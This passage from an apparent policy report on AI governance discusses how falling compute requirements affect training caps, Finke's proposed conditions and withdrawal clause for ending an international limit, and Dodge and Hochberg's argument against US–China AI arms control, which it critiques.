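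They could instead lower the cap, but to hold ability constant for five years they would have to cut it to about 5.5 × 10²² operations. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier for GPT-5, a run of that size would take 100 chips 16 days and cost about $77,000. Inspectors who had started with a few enormous data centres would then have to monitor university departments.

Scher and colleagues anticipated this, and their proposal would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Enforcing that rule would be much more intrusive than counting chips, because inspectors would have to find out what researchers are working on.

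A cap might also change how quickly training becomes more efficient. Researchers need computing power to test new methods, so smaller runs could slow them down. But companies that could not buy more computing power would put more effort into using it well.

### Finke on ending a limit

Finke starts from a cap signed by the NATO countries and China, with some weaker states outside it, and asks how the signatories should decide to loosen it. A good condition for raising the cap would reflect the actual danger, be easy to verify, let governments change their minds, and have worked in other treaties. Finke ranks accuracy about the danger first and precedent last.

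Every proposed way to decide when the cap should end has drawbacks. A fixed end date is simple and familiar but unrelated to the danger, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race. Governments could instead wait for a period without serious AI accidents, but somebody who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident, and an accident-free period under the cap is weak evidence about what would happen without it. A council of experts might judge the danger better, though governments would have to accept its judgement over their own.

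Finke would impose the limits at once and settle the conditions for lifting them later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The proposal is modelled on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members promised research before cuts, but it would start with limits because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion.

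A member could also withdraw on four months' notice, citing extraordinary events. Finke chose that period because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would omit the clause, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty was relatively successful and nobody could leave it for about the first 14 years.

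The scheme is poorly suited to falling compute requirements. It provides for raising the cap in steps, but holding ability constant would mean lowering it. The notice period is based on an outsider having to build a data centre, but if the same ability needs a fraction of the computation, the outsider may be able to use one it already has. The agreement also ends unless the parties agree on conditions or an extension, so a government that wants the limits gone can refuse both.

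Finke suggests limiting abilities directly, for example by banning systems that can copy themselves or carry out cyber attacks at a certain level without human help. Efficiency gains would not weaken such a rule, but nobody yet has a definition of these abilities that a determined developer could not get around.

### The case against an agreement

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that the United States should refuse to negotiate any limits on AI with China. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, drafted most of the middle section, which contains much of the argument about verification.

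Their main objection is that compliance would be unequal. American courts and regulators would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party could let its own companies ignore it, in which case only the United States would slow down. They argue that even if both countries complied honestly, China would benefit, because it is behind and any pause in the leader's progress helps the follower.

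They also doubt that a treaty can limit AI. Arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, but the same AI model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, so inspectors would have nothing to count. They cite Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared nuclear technology for civilian use, some of which ended up helping weapons programmes. They think a cooperative framework for AI would likewise spread the technology it was meant to govern.

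Dodge and Hochberg propose controlling supply. They argue that the United States and its allies, which have most of the advanced chips, chipmaking machines and skilled engineers, should deny all of these to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea while moving as fast as possible themselves. The two cite estimates that this advantage halves every five to ten years.

Opponents of a ban on open weights can also argue that it would give influence to any country that stayed out. If most producers stopped publishing, that country would become the only supplier of free models to governments that cannot afford their own. China's partnerships suggest that it would value that position, and the United States would not want to leave it to China, so each has a reason to keep publishing in case the other does. Published weights also let any government test a model without the producer's permission, as British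 testers did with GLM-5.2, whereas governments can examine a closed model only on terms its owner accepts.

### How strong the objections are

The point about the follower is sound. In Gan's model, too, a pause shortens the time the follower would need to catch up. A leading government would accept such a pause only if it feared the technology more than it feared losing the lead. Cheating would also matter more than it did with germ weapons, which the United States could renounce alone because it had little use for them. Under an unverified cap on AI, it would have to give up something it values highly.

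The claim that China wants limits because it intends to cheat has much less support. Dodge and Hochberg infer it from Chinese conduct in trade and from German and Soviet violations of arms treaties. China has promoted cooperation and shared rules, but neither Beijing's published accounts of the 2026 summits nor the APEC statement proposes a cap on training. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a November essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced AI could threaten human survival but did not call for slowing down.

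Dodge and Hochberg's preferred policy, denying computing power to China, also depends on the kind of monitoring they consider impossible. American officials have to know where the chips are, who owns them and who is renting time on them. The two want to control even "the chips already in the wild". A government that could do this could also check much of what a compute cap requires, and more easily if its rival cooperated. Dodge and Hochberg concede that current enforcement leaks, citing Chinese organisations that rented restricted chips through cloud services. Leaks too serious for a treaty would be a serious problem for denial as well.

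Denying rivals chips does not rule out an agreement with them. The United States could offer to relax some controls in return for limits on training, and it would have the most leverage before its advantage in chips fades.

One objection to a total ban is that a single holdout would capture the market for open models. This objection is weaker against an agreement to test models before release, since a producer could still publish every model that passed. Governments could start from the APEC phrase "strong security assurance" in drafting such an agreement, if they defined it.

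### Rivalry, fear and cost

Of the three possible obstacles, cost explains the least about the state of AI agreements in late 2026. If cost were decisive, states should find frontier training the easiest part of AI to limit, because it is the most expensive. Only a few companies can pay for it, and most are in two countries. Yet neither country's government has proposed limiting it.

Rivalry between the United States and China explains more. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he and Xi favoured minimal guardrails but did not discuss what they would be. Three days before that meeting, Washington announced new limits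 on Chinese access to advanced chips. The two governments' agreements do not restrict the AI race. They cover talks, an alert channel, and a rule about military decisions that Bessent himself presented as separate from competition.

But Washington and Moscow were more hostile to each other than Washington and Beijing are now, and they still limited missiles because both feared nuclear war. Finke's proposal assumes that governments will come to fear AI in the same way, and there is little sign that they do. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), though he now speaks of joint guardrails. Xi is more cautious in public, but his government promotes open models abroad. Both concede some danger, but neither has treated it as a reason to give up an advantage. Neither government fears AI enough to overcome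 their rivalry, which is therefore the main obstacle to an agreement.

A serious accident could quickly change that, whereas the fall in computing requirements is steady and hard to reverse. If they halve every eight months, a cap that covers a few dozen data centres when talks begin might have to cover hundreds of smaller sites by the time governments ratify it.
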